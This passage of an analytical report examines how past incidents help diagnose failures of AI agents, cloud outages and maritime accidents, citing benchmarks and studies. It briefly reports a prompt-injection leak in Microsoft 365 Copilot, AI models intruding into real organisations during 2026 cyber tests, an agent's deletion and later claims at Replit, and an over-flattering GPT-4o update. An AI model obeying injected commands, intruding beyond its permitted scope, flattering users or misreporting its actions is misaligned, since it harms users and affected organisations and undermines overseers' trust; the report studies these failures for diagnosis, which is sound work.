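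Without such records, an outsider can only partly explain the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak. Public advisories outline the attack, but they don't explain why the assistant complied. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway. Either would produce the same leak, so an analyst who uses the case as a precedent for a new leak should list both as hypotheses.

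The model's written reasoning could help separate the two, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes it among the records investigators need. But this reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action. An investigator with access to the system could also rerun the incident with the same model version and settings, then change one thing at a time. If labelling the email as untrusted stopped the leak, that would favour the explanation that Copilot had confused the attacker's commands with its user's.

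Logs may not be kept for long. As of May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. An analyst who works for the company involved should therefore secure the logs before searching for precedents, since the incident database will still be available later. Users also have some of the evidence, including the permissions they granted and the software on their machines.

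Developers can also lack an explanation for a failure. Paeth and colleagues point out that customers may have customised the system, or that its logs may have missed the relevant inputs or become corrupted. Even good records may not identify a single cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. It suspected that several changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, may have caused the problem in combination. An analyst who tested only one of those changes against a new failure could find no effect and wrongly dismiss the whole explanation.

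Outside analysts can do the first four steps without these records. They can then name the record that would settle the question, so that a journalist or regulator can request it.

### The 2026 test-environment disclosures

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed within ten days of each other that models had broken into outside organisations during security tests. The companies gave different causes for the incidents, although each incident looks like an ideal precedent for the other.

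OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then said on 30 July that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). In both cases, the developer was testing a model's hacking skills, and the model reached real systems outside the test.

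According to the Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, while Anthropic blamed a configuration error in its own case. Anthropic's test environments were supposed to have no internet connection, and it told the models so in their prompts, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the environments connected.

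If OpenAI's explanation also applied to the Anthropic incidents, the test environments would have been properly closed at the start and a model would have defeated a barrier. According to Anthropic, the environments were open from the beginning, so the explanation doesn't fit. The two causes also need different remedies. Repairing a previously unknown flaw wouldn't have closed a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and checking the configuration might not have revealed the flaw.

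Anthropic's three incidents are also less independent than they look. They involved three different models, but all three reached the internet because of misconfigured test environments. For an analyst estimating how often such environments fail, the incidents are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they broke into them. Anthropic says that in most cases the models believed the systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional target that had the same domain name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* would classify the access to real systems as a contextual factor and the confusion as an error of understanding, based on misleading information from the people running the test.

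A rival hypothesis is that a model recognised the systems as real and carried on. If so, its transcript might show it doubting the exercise and then intruding further. Anthropic reports that its research model stopped once it recognised a real production system, and that it found no evidence of any model pursuing a goal of its own. But Anthropic qualifies its account with "in most cases", so there may be exceptions, and outsiders depend on the company's reading of the transcripts because they belong to Anthropic.

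Reuters reports that Anthropic launched its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) dates the start to 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first announcement. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations the day the review began and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The review covered 141,006 test sessions. The earliest incidents dated from April, and two of the three organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

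The precedent was valuable even though its cause didn't fit, because it led Anthropic to ask whether its own models had reached outside systems. If the company had looked only for exploits like the one OpenAI described, it might have missed incidents that began with an open connection. A system owner responding to a warning should first search for the same outcome, then investigate the cause of any incidents they find. Anthropic has urged other AI companies to conduct similar reviews.

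### Anchoring on the first precedent

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one encounters. An analyst who had read OpenAI's account first might search Anthropic's transcripts for an exploited flaw and treat the internet connection as a minor detail. Each ambiguous line would then seem to confirm the explanation the analyst already had in mind.

Research on problem solving suggests that a misleading precedent can be worse than none. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Ross taught people six principles of probability, each with its own story, and then gave them new problems. Compared with problems that had unfamiliar stories, people did better when the story resembled the one taught with the correct principle and worse when it resembled one taught with a wrong principle. An analyst whose first search result is only a surface match is in much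 the same position as the people who did worse, although the experiment didn't test anchoring directly, because Ross varied the resemblance between the stories and not the order in which people saw them.

Expertise helps people judge a precedent more than it helps them find one. In a 1988 study by Novick, both expert and novice mathematicians often began with an earlier problem that only looked similar, but the experts rejected it sooner. An experienced investigator may be just as likely as a novice to think of the wrong precedent, but has the advantage of knowing what to check. A deadline that leaves no time for checking would remove much of that advantage.

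Comparing candidates side by side may also help, since people in the experiments by Gentner and colleagues were much better at recognising a shared causal structure than at remembering a case that had it. Before adopting either explanation, the analyst could read the top result from the cause list and the top result from the narrative list, then write one sentence for each on what caused the harm, leaving out the company, the product and the setting. If the sentence for the top narrative match no longer resembles the new failure, the match was probably superficial.

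Some other precautions are sensible, though the evidence for them is indirect. The analyst can write down two or three possible causes before searching, so that the first precedent's cause isn't the only one considered. A colleague who hasn't seen the search results can read the logs and propose their own explanation. It also helps to decide in advance which observation would rule out the favoured cause. For the Tesla pileup, a record of the driver pressing the brake first would count heavily against the misread-object hypothesis, and an analyst who has written this down beforehand will find it harder to explain away.

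## Results from diagnosing failures of AI agents

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether similar past cases help people or programs diagnose public AI incidents. The closest experiments use logs that record every step an AI agent took. Experts mark where each failed run went wrong, and researchers then measure how often a language model finds the same place, with and without past failures to consult.

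### Finding the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of diagnosing failures in teams of agents that take turns. A program has to name the agent that made the decisive mistake and the step at which it happened. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into success. If a log contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one is the right answer.

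Suppose a team of agents has to find a number in a report. At step 4, one agent opens the wrong edition. At step 7, another misspells the author's name in a note. At step 9, a third copies the number from the wrong edition into the final answer. The decisive error is the one at step 4, because it came first, although catching the problem at step 9 might also have saved the run. Correcting the spelling would not have fixed the answer.

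The dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts to answer questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each question, and these logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They voted on one another's uncertain labels, often disagreed, and then discussed those labels until they reached a consensus. Later papers sometimes cite a disagreement rate of over 50%, but that rate covers only the uncertain labels.

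The definition requires replacing a step and checking whether the run then succeeds, but the experts judged whether it would by reading the logs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for running the corrected version. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against having a single right answer, because many failures have several valid explanations. Low scores on Who&When are therefore partly due to marking that accepts only one answer.

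The scores were low. With the language model GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. A random guess finds the step in 19.1% of the short logs and 4.2% of the Magentic-One logs.

### Condensing past failures into schemas

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORRECT*, tried to improve on this by giving the model lessons from earlier failures. A language model reads a log in which the decisive error is already labelled and writes a short schema with three parts:

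- **Signatures:** what the error looks like in an agent's behaviour.
- **Context:** the conditions that usually surround it.
- **Detection rules:** questions to ask of a new log to see whether the same error is present.

One schema, for example, covers incomplete searches. Its signature is a search that leaves out necessary criteria, its context is a task that requires precise filtering of outside data, and its detection rule is to ask whether the agent's search was complete and accurate.

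To save effort, the method groups similar failures and writes one schema per group. When a new run fails, the method retrieves the schemas with the highest cosine similarity to that run's log and gives them to the model with the log. In the tests, Yu and colleagues withheld the schema made from the log being diagnosed.

The table shows how often each model named the exact step on Who&When, where all the failures occurred naturally:

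| Model | Magentic-One, no schemas | Magentic-One, with schemas | Assembled teams, no schemas | Assembled teams, with schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.5% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 10.3% | 31.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 6.9% | 25.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.7% | 6.9% | 19.1% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 | 8.6% | 17.2% | 18.3% | 38.1% |

Accuracy improved in nine of the ten comparisons, but the Magentic-One results come from only 58 logs. GPT-5 went from 5 correct answers to 10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3 to 4. If the schemas had no effect and five answers changed, all five would still change in the same direction about 6% of the time. The improvement across all five models is stronger evidence, although they all diagnosed the same logs.

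GPT-5's gain on the assembled teams is much larger, at about 25 logs out of 126. However, GPT-5 started slightly below random guessing, and its accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 58.8% when answers one step away from the right one also counted. On the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 56.0% to 55.2%, although it named the exact step more often.

On the short logs, the schemas mostly turned near misses into exact hits. This may be partly because they showed the model how the annotators number steps. The instructions given with the schemas tell the model to read the log from step 0, and each schema gives the step number of its own error. A model that had been counting from 1, or marking the start of an error differently, could learn the annotators' convention from this without understanding the failure any better. Yu and colleagues don't test this explanation. On the Magentic-One logs,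 GPT-5 improved by about eight points on both measures, which suggests that the schemas did lead it to the right part of the log.

Methods that use no past cases have since done better. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how the steps in a log depend on one another, found the exact step in 46.0% of the assembled teams' logs and 29.1% of Magentic-One's. It also reports 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 working alone, about the same as the best results with schemas. The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues withheld the correct answers to the teams' questions, which makes diagnosis harder. Still, using a different model or reading the log more systematically may help at least as much as retrieving past cases.

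### How much the match matters

If schemas help because they describe similar failures, irrelevant ones should be useless. Yu and colleagues tested this on the Magentic-One logs by replacing some or all of five retrieved schemas with random ones:

| Model | No schemas | Five random schemas | Five matched schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.5% | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 8.6% | 12.1% | 17.2% |

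For both models, random schemas added about two correct answers and matching added about three more. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't come from finding a precedent. Even a random schema shows the model what a diagnosis looks like and comes with the instruction to check each step in turn. Yu and colleagues interpret the result as robustness to poor retrieval, which is fair, but comparing schemas with no schemas also overstates the value of the search. For the same reason, a test of precedents on AI incidents should include a condition with random cases.

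Most of the other ablations suggest modest effects. On the Magentic-One logs, Qwen-2.5-7B got within one step of the error 8.6% of the time with no schemas, 12.1% with one, 13.8% with five and 15.5% with ten. Yu and colleagues used ten schemas for these logs and one for the assembled teams, and chose both numbers using the same logs on which they report results. This probably inflates the method's results a little, especially for Qwen, the model they used to make the choice.

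Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy was also higher when GPT-5 wrote the schemas (12.2%) than when the weaker Qwen-72B did (10.3%), a difference of about one correctly diagnosed log. Some of the small model's gains in the main results may therefore come from GPT-5's better analysis of the original failures.

A good match can also point to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One log, the browsing agent failed at step 4 to find a volume in a University of Leicester paper. At step 12, it stayed on a page of search results when it should have opened the paper's own page. The schema on incomplete searches fits both steps, but the model wrongly chose step 12, the more obvious example. An analyst could make the same mistake by choosing the step that most resembles a past failure when the cause came earlier.

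A diagnosis method can be useful even if it is often wrong. When Yu and colleagues restarted failed Magentic-One runs from the step the method picked, 20% succeeded, compared with 10% from a random step.

### Whole logs and condensed ones

Yu and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B whole logs of similar failures instead of the schemas that summarize them. On the assembled teams, accuracy fell from 19.1% with no past cases to 15.9%, or four fewer correct answers. On the Magentic-One logs, it rose from 3.5% to 5.2%, or one more correct answer, while schemas raised it to 12.1%.

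They give two reasons why whole logs work badly. First, about 17% of the logs exceed 32,000 tokens, which is more than some models can process at once. Second, the few lines that explain the failure are mixed in with tool output and details of one particular question.

Noise is a more plausible explanation for this result than length. If the past log concerns a different question, the model has to work out which of its details matter, and a small model may confuse the two cases. Zhang and colleagues did find that diagnosis accuracy fell as logs grew and came close to zero for the longest, and *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes the same decline. But length doesn't explain the result here very well, because whole past logs made diagnosis worse for the assembled teams, whose logs have at most 10 steps, and not for Magentic-One, whose logs are much longer.

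The result comes from one small model, and the differences amount to only a few logs. A current model that can take in far more text might do better. The result is a good reason to test condensed cases against full ones, but it is only weak evidence that full ones do harm.

An analyst who condenses an AI incident also has to decide what to leave out. Yu and colleagues' schemas were safe to shorten because the experts had already identified the error. If nobody knows the cause, a detail that seems irrelevant could explain the failure.

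### Do agent failures recur?

Retrieval can help only if similar failures recur. Yu and colleagues argue that they do, because over 80% of the failures in Who&When have at least one counterpart with a similarity of 0.8 or more.

This is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how unrelated logs score on the same measure. It used embeddings based on the language model BERT, which often give high scores to texts that have little in common. The logs also share a lot of material, since the questions come from the same two benchmarks and 58 of the logs feature the same five agents.

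Each log also has 183 possible counterparts. If only 1% of unrelated pairs reached 0.8, and the pairs were independent, the probability that a log would have at least one such counterpart by chance would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸³, or 84%. The reported figure could therefore arise even if no failure had recurred. Two logs can also be similar everywhere except at the step that went wrong.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests for recurrence more directly. It explains an agent's error, then gives the agent new tasks to check whether it makes the same error again, which similar wording can't establish.

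Yu and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, CORRECT-Error, with over 2,000 logs. They started with successful runs and matched each one to the most similar labelled failure. They then had GPT-5 plan how to introduce a comparable error and rewrite a step to contain it. Human judges could hardly tell these failures from natural ones.

The benchmark isn't a fair test of retrieval, even though its errors are realistic, because its construction guarantees that they recur. A method that diagnoses failures by looking up similar ones is therefore bound to do well. If the 184 failures in Who&When had been used as templates equally often, each would have about 11 copies. The prompt for planning an error also includes guidelines for detecting the original one.

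With schemas, Qwen-2.5-7B got within one step of the error more often, by 20.1 percentage points on runs generated by GPT-4o-mini and 16.8 points on runs generated by GPT-5-nano, both averaged over seven sets of tasks. On the natural failures in Who&When, the same model gained 6.9 points for Magentic-One and 3.9 for the assembled teams. In the synthetic results, the scores with schemas are identical in both halves of the benchmark for three of the seven sets of tasks, although the scores without schemas differ. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of the two averages is unreliable.

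AgentErrorBench, another team's collection of failed runs, provides better support. Schemas raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy within one step from 36% to 46% on its questions for AI assistants, from 22% to 35% on simulated household tasks and from 16% to 24% on online shopping. The labels have a slightly different meaning, since they mark the mistakes that set off a cascade of faulty reasoning, according to *DCFA* (2026). But the gains are consistent, and Yu and colleagues didn't create the errors themselves.

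### Other studies that retrieve past failures

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their program inspects screenshots from a failed run and names the step and type of error. It can also retrieve condensed diagnoses of earlier failures, and its instructions are to discard any whose conditions don't match the new case. They measured whether the diagnosis helped an agent complete 144 tasks that it had failed:

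| Help given to the agent | Restarted near the error | Continued from the end of the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 tasks completed | 18 |
| Program's diagnosis | 41 | 31 |
| Diagnosis plus past failures | 43 | 37 |
| Human diagnosis | 46 | 42 |

A diagnosis helped a great deal, but adding past failures to it helped little. In the first column, past failures added only two tasks, which is close to a null result, even though those runs restarted from the step that human experts had identified, while the runs with only the program's diagnosis restarted from the program's own guess. The second column is a fairer comparison because every run continued from the same point, and there past failures added six tasks. But the agent could also consult past failures while it worked, so they may have improved the repair without improving the diagnosis.

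The labels in this study look more reliable than those in Who&When. Before discussing their answers, two annotators chose the same step in 85.8% of the 204 failures in the full dataset. However, they seem to have been checking diagnoses the program proposed, which could have led both to choose the same step.

A wrong diagnosis stored in the collection can mislead every later search, as a copied GMF label can. To guard against this, Li, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) store an error pattern only after running a check that confirms it, in *Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems*. They report better results than earlier methods on Who&When, particularly for finding the step where the error occurred, and say the stored patterns carry over to other kinds of task.

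*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses past failures to rescue an agent during a run. When the system detects that the agent is stuck or reasoning badly, it retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. Matching has a similar effect here, although the task differs from explaining a failure afterwards. On web shopping and web navigation tasks, replacing matched lessons with random ones lowered scores by about 29% on average. Removing all lessons lowered them by about 38%, so here too random lessons were better than none.

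Ji and colleagues also found that too much advice harms performance. When they constantly showed the agent the whole collection of lessons, its average score on the shopping tasks fell from 0.364 to 0.296, even though it could still retrieve the relevant lessons when it needed them. One agent that was constantly shown such lessons found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

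Some experiments let the program retrieve a failed attempt at the same task, so they don't test precedents at all. *HALO* (2026), on an agent that designs optical components, acknowledges that its retrieval test measures reuse within an existing history of failures, not transfer to new tasks. This is similar to the difference between report linking and a precedent search. Who&When may have a mild version of this problem. Yu and colleagues showed that schemas from Magentic-One's failures helped to diagnose the assembled teams, but both kinds of team answered questions from the same benchmarks, so some schemas may have come from the same questions as the failures being diagnosed.

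### How public incidents differ

In these experiments, the program is given the complete log, which is guaranteed to contain the answer. An analyst working from a news report about the Replit deletion has neither advantage, because the report describes the deletion and some of the agent's later claims but few of the earlier steps.

Who&When also requires every answer to name an agent and a step, but many incidents have causes outside the agents' steps. One such cause was the open internet connection in Anthropic's security tests. A program trained to name a step would have had to pick one of the models' actions instead. CUADebug's dataset allows for outside causes, such as a failure of the computer system, but the annotators chose that category for only 13 of 204 failures.

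Failures are also more likely to recur in logs from one system than in the AIID, which collects incidents from many companies, each with its own software. Magentic-One's five agents have the same instructions and tools in every run, so the same weakness can show up repeatedly. A company searching its own agents' logs is in nearly the same position as these researchers, so it can expect more from retrieval than an outsider searching public records.

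The hardest difference to overcome is that experts had found the decisive error in each log before a model condensed it into a schema, while many GMF labels in the AIID are only "potential". A language model could write an equally tidy schema from a news report, including detection rules, but it might be guessing at the cause.

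## Results from cloud outages and maritime accidents

Cloud companies and maritime tribunals have thousands of past failures with investigated causes, which AI incident collections lack. Engineers who repair an email service can inspect its logs and record why it failed. When a ship runs aground in Korean waters, a tribunal can investigate and publish its findings. Researchers can hide these causes from a language model, ask it to work them out with and without past cases, and compare its answers with the recorded causes.

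The recorded causes have gaps too. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) read 3,000 causes recorded by Microsoft engineers and kept 2,621. The rest contained nothing useful; some, for instance, were only a link to another page. The engineers' causes are still a much better answer key than the AIID's cause labels, many of which are guesses by outsiders.

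### Training a model on past outages

Ahmed and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, using 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. They gave language models the title and summary available when each incident was first reported, and asked for the root cause. They had fine-tuned the models on the root causes of about 36,000 earlier incidents, but the models didn't look up past incidents when answering.

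A severe outage can trigger hundreds of reports with the same cause, so the researchers first deleted exact copies, which reduced the number of recorded causes from 123,953 to 57,520. If the copies had stayed in, a model could have scored well by recognising another report on the same outage, without diagnosing the cause.

The main measure was BLEU-4, which runs from 0 to 100. It scores how many phrases of up to four words an answer shares with the recorded cause. The best fine-tuned model, a version of GPT-3.5, scored 4.24, compared with 1.35 for the same model without fine-tuning. Both scores are low, partly because engineers can describe the same cause in many ways.

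BLEU-4 was a poor guide to whether a cause was right. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 4.21, almost the same as GPT-3.5, but gave only 160 different answers for the 2,621 incidents. It repeated vague phrases that fit many outages. Ahmed and colleagues then interviewed 25 of the engineers who had handled the incidents. On a 1-to-5 scale for correctness, the engineers gave GPT-3.5's causes an average of 2.56 and RoBERTa's 1.56. The comparison favoured GPT-3.5, because the engineers rated the best of its five answers but had only one from RoBERTa. The correlation between the text scores and the engineers' ratings ranged from −0.42 to 0.62, with no clear pattern.

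The engineers rated only models that had learned from past incidents. The study therefore shows that past incidents make a model's answers read more like the record, but not how much more often they help the model identify the correct cause.

### Faults that return within days

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, studied 653 incidents from one year at a single Microsoft email service. Their system, RCACopilot, starts by collecting diagnostic data. In one incident, the alert showed only that a server couldn't connect to another machine. The diagnostic data showed that one process was using 14,923 of the server's 15,276 open network sockets, so the server had run out of ports.

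RCACopilot then retrieves five past incidents with different causes, and GPT-4 chooses the one most likely to share the new incident's cause, or answers that the cause is new. To rank past incidents, the system uses the distance between embeddings, *d*, and the time between the incidents, *t*:

similarity = 1 / (1 + d) × e^(−0.3t)

If *t* is in days, an incident with identical diagnostic data has a similarity of 1 on the same day, 0.05 after ten days and 0.002 after twenty. The system therefore gives almost no weight to incidents more than a few weeks old.

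This formula suits the email service, where 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. One kind of fault caused by invalid customer settings occurred 11 times in 15 days. Chen and colleagues suggest that some faults return because nobody has fully fixed them. Such a retrieved incident is closer to what McGregor and colleagues call a variant than to a precedent from a different system. The formula would be a bad choice for AI incidents. It would have given practically no weight to the 2015 bear repellent accident in Texas when an investigator looked into the one in New Jersey three years later.

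RCACopilot achieved a micro-F1 of 0.766, which here is roughly the share of incidents it classified correctly. Its macro-F1, which weights rare and common causes equally, was only 0.533. Retrieval helps little when a cause is rare, and about a quarter of the 653 incidents had a cause the team hadn't seen before.

Chen and colleagues report that RCACopilot beat all their baselines, including two conventional classifiers and fine-tuned language models. But these baselines also learned from past incidents, so the result doesn't show how much past incidents help. A comparison with GPT-4 alone would also be hard to interpret. The right answers are the team's own labels, such as "DispatcherTaskCancelled", so a model that has never seen them could identify the cause correctly but give it the wrong name.

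### Past outages in the prompt

In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) retrieved similar past incidents and put them in GPT-4's prompt, together with their causes. This avoided retraining a large model to keep up with new outages every day, which is expensive. They used 101,308 incidents from a large cloud provider, sorted them by date and kept 1,000 for the final test.

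Averaged over several text metrics, GPT-4 scored 49.7% higher with past incidents than without them. With past incidents, it also scored 24.8% higher than a fine-tuned GPT-3, and engineers rated the causes it proposed 43.5% higher for correctness. The last two figures don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3 and could draw on 98,308 past incidents, while the fine-tuned model was trained on only the most recent 20,000.

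The 49.7% is a fairer comparison, but it has two possible sources. Zhang and colleagues point out that a past incident gives the model both knowledge about the services involved and an example of what an answer should look like. The example can raise a text score even if the proposed cause is wrong.

How Zhang and colleagues split their data could also have affected the result. If the three sets are in chronological order as listed in the paper, the 2,000 validation incidents fall between the searchable incidents and the test incidents, a gap of about 12 days at roughly 160 incidents a day. This gap makes it unlikely that GPT-4 copied an answer from another report on the same outage. But if faults return as quickly as they did in the email service, the gap also excluded many of the most useful precedents from the search, and retrieval could work better in practice than in the test.

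A past incident can't show the current state of the system. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) therefore tested an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, including retrieval tools. The test followed Ahmed and colleagues' set-up without fine-tuning. According to the summary by Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, the agent performed about as well as retrieval-only methods and made up fewer facts. In a separate case study, a Microsoft team gave such an agent access to the team's own diagnostic resources.

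### Cloud research in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, much of the research had moved on to agents that inspect the failing system. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) found 145 papers published up to November 2025 on analysing software logs with language models. Root cause analysis was among the fastest-growing topics.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models without giving them any past incidents. In 48,000 simulated runs, the models had to find the cause of a failure from alerts and a map of how the system's parts depend on one another. Riddell and colleagues chose this set-up because collections of past incidents and elaborate teams of agents make it hard to tell whether a model reasons well. According to Seegers and colleagues' summary, the study found that a model that forms an early theory or picks up a hint from its prompt rarely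 abandons it, even when later evidence contradicts it. A model given a misleading past incident might hold on to it in the same way.

Most of the earlier studies used private data, which other researchers couldn't check. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset built from 950 incident reports by Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The companies wrote these reports after solving each problem, so Tran and colleagues removed sentences that revealed the cause.

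They then tested GPT-4.1 with and without the five most similar past incidents from the same company. The table gives its ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the record:

| System | Causes, no past incidents | Causes, five past incidents | Fixes, no past incidents | Fixes, five past incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 14.9 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
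| Google Cloud | 14.4 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| GitHub | 11.5 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 14.2 |

Tran and colleagues also used three other text scores. Across all four scores and three systems, past incidents improved 7 of 12 results for causes and 11 of 12 for fixes. They suggest that fixes are more uniform than causes. For example, a company may roll back a faulty change many times a year, even if each change broke something different.

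The tests are small, with between 35 and 55 incidents per system. Tran and colleagues also don't say whether the scores without past incidents come from the same test incidents or from the whole dataset. If they come from the whole dataset, that could account for differences of a point or two.

Their manual check is more informative than any of the text scores. They read 375 causes proposed by three models for 125 incidents and judged 99 (26.4%) correct. Only 7 matched the record precisely. Two of the three models received no past incidents in any experiment, and the check seems to cover only answers given without them. It is therefore unknown whether retrieval increases the share of correct causes in this dataset.

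A wrong answer can still get a high text score. In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model's answer named the "file upload functionality" and suggested a fault in the backend service, the API or the database, yet it scored highly. Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often write causes in the form "A due to B", where A is what customers noticed and B is what went wrong. The model can copy A from the incident summary, so its answer shares many words with the record even if it gets B wrong.

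### Searching Korean maritime cases

Maritime accidents involve ships with different owners, crews and equipment, so they match the variety of AI incidents more closely than outages at a single email service do. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 13,329 reports by the Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal from 1971 to 2025. That is about nine times the number of incidents in the AIID, and each report comes from an official inquiry.

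Kim and Kim divided each report into three fields: a summary of the accident, the tribunal's account of its causes, and the disposition (the administrative outcome). For each field, they ranked the cases once by matching words with BM25 and once by comparing embeddings, then combined the six rankings with reciprocal rank fusion. They used 70% of the cases as the searchable collection and kept 15%, or about 2,000, for the final test.

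No expert had marked which past cases were relevant to which accidents, so Kim and Kim calculated relevance from each report's metadata:

relevance = 0.5 × keywords + 0.4 × type + 0.05 × tribunal + 0.05 / (1 + years)

"Keywords" measures how much the two cases' keywords overlap, from 0 to 1, with rare keywords counting more. "Type" is 1 if both accidents are of the same type, such as fires, and otherwise 0. "Tribunal" is 1 if the cases fall under the same regional jurisdiction, and "years" is the number of years between them. A case counts as relevant if it scores more than 0.5.

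This formula gives heavy weight to the type of accident. Two fires count as relevant if their keyword overlap is a little over 0.2, even if they happened decades apart in different regions. A collision and a stranding that both happened because the person on watch fell asleep would need an overlap of more than 0.8, even if they happened in the same year and region. Some of the keywords describe causes, but the formula would still reject most precedents that share only a cause. An analyst explaining a failure would want those precedents, as with Operator's purchase and the Replit deletion.

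The main measure was normalised recall, the share of relevant cases that a search finds, adjusted for the length of the results list. If 300 past cases are relevant but the list has room for only 100, a search that finds 55 of them scores 0.55. Kim and Kim also calculated nDCG, which rewards putting the most relevant cases near the top:

| What the program searched | Normalised recall | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
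| Whole reports | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Summaries only | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Causes only | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Summaries and causes | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| All three fields | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| All three fields, with BM25 added | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The first five rows use embeddings alone. Searching the fields separately raised recall from 0.18 to 0.50, by far the biggest gain, and adding BM25 raised it to 0.55. Kim and Kim's explanation is that a single embedding of a whole report mixes the story, the causes and the outcome, which dilutes all three. This is plausible, and a good reason to try separate fields for AI incidents too.

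The size of the gain is harder to trust because the scores for separate fields almost add up. Summaries alone scored 0.179 and causes alone scored 0.145. Together they scored 0.306, close to the sum of 0.324. This would be surprisingly good for a single list of 100 results, since fusing two lists usually drops some relevant cases from each. It would be unremarkable if the program took 100 results from each field, returning a longer list. Kim and Kim say that they retrieved 100 passages, but not whether this means 100 from each field or 100 in the combined list.

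Searching the causes alone gave the worst results. If the formula measured whether two accidents had the same cause, the tribunal's account of the causes should be one of the most useful sections to search. The disposition helped much more. Kim and Kim take this as a sign that outcomes distinguish accidents that sound alike but have different causes. But their formula has no separate term for the cause, so the result could equally mean that tribunals write similar dispositions for accidents of the same type.

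### Better explanations but nearly the same causes

Kim and Kim next tested whether the retrieved cases helped a language model explain an accident. A Qwen model read a description of the accident, wrote a short account of the cause, and chose labels from the tribunal's taxonomy, which has a few main groups and 24 detailed causes. It did this once without past cases and once with 40 retrieved passages, typically from 10 to 13 cases.

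| Measure | No precedents | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by a language model (1–5) | 3.34 | 3.72 |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.192 | 0.206 |
| Similarity in meaning to the tribunal's account | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| Accuracy on the main cause group | 0.771 | 0.774 |
| F1 on detailed causes | 0.460 | 0.490 |

F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. The improvement of 0.03 is modest but probably real, given the number of cases. Accuracy on the main cause group rose by only 0.003. If Kim and Kim tested all 2,000 or so held-out cases, that is about six more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

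The rating rose so much more partly because it measured something else. Kim and Kim asked the judging model to assess overall coherence and grounding. A model that has just read a dozen tribunal findings can write a specific, well-supported account in the same style, whether or not it has identified the right cause. Tran and colleagues refused to use a language model as a judge in their study because they were concerned that such models favour their own answers, lack specialist knowledge and score inconsistently.

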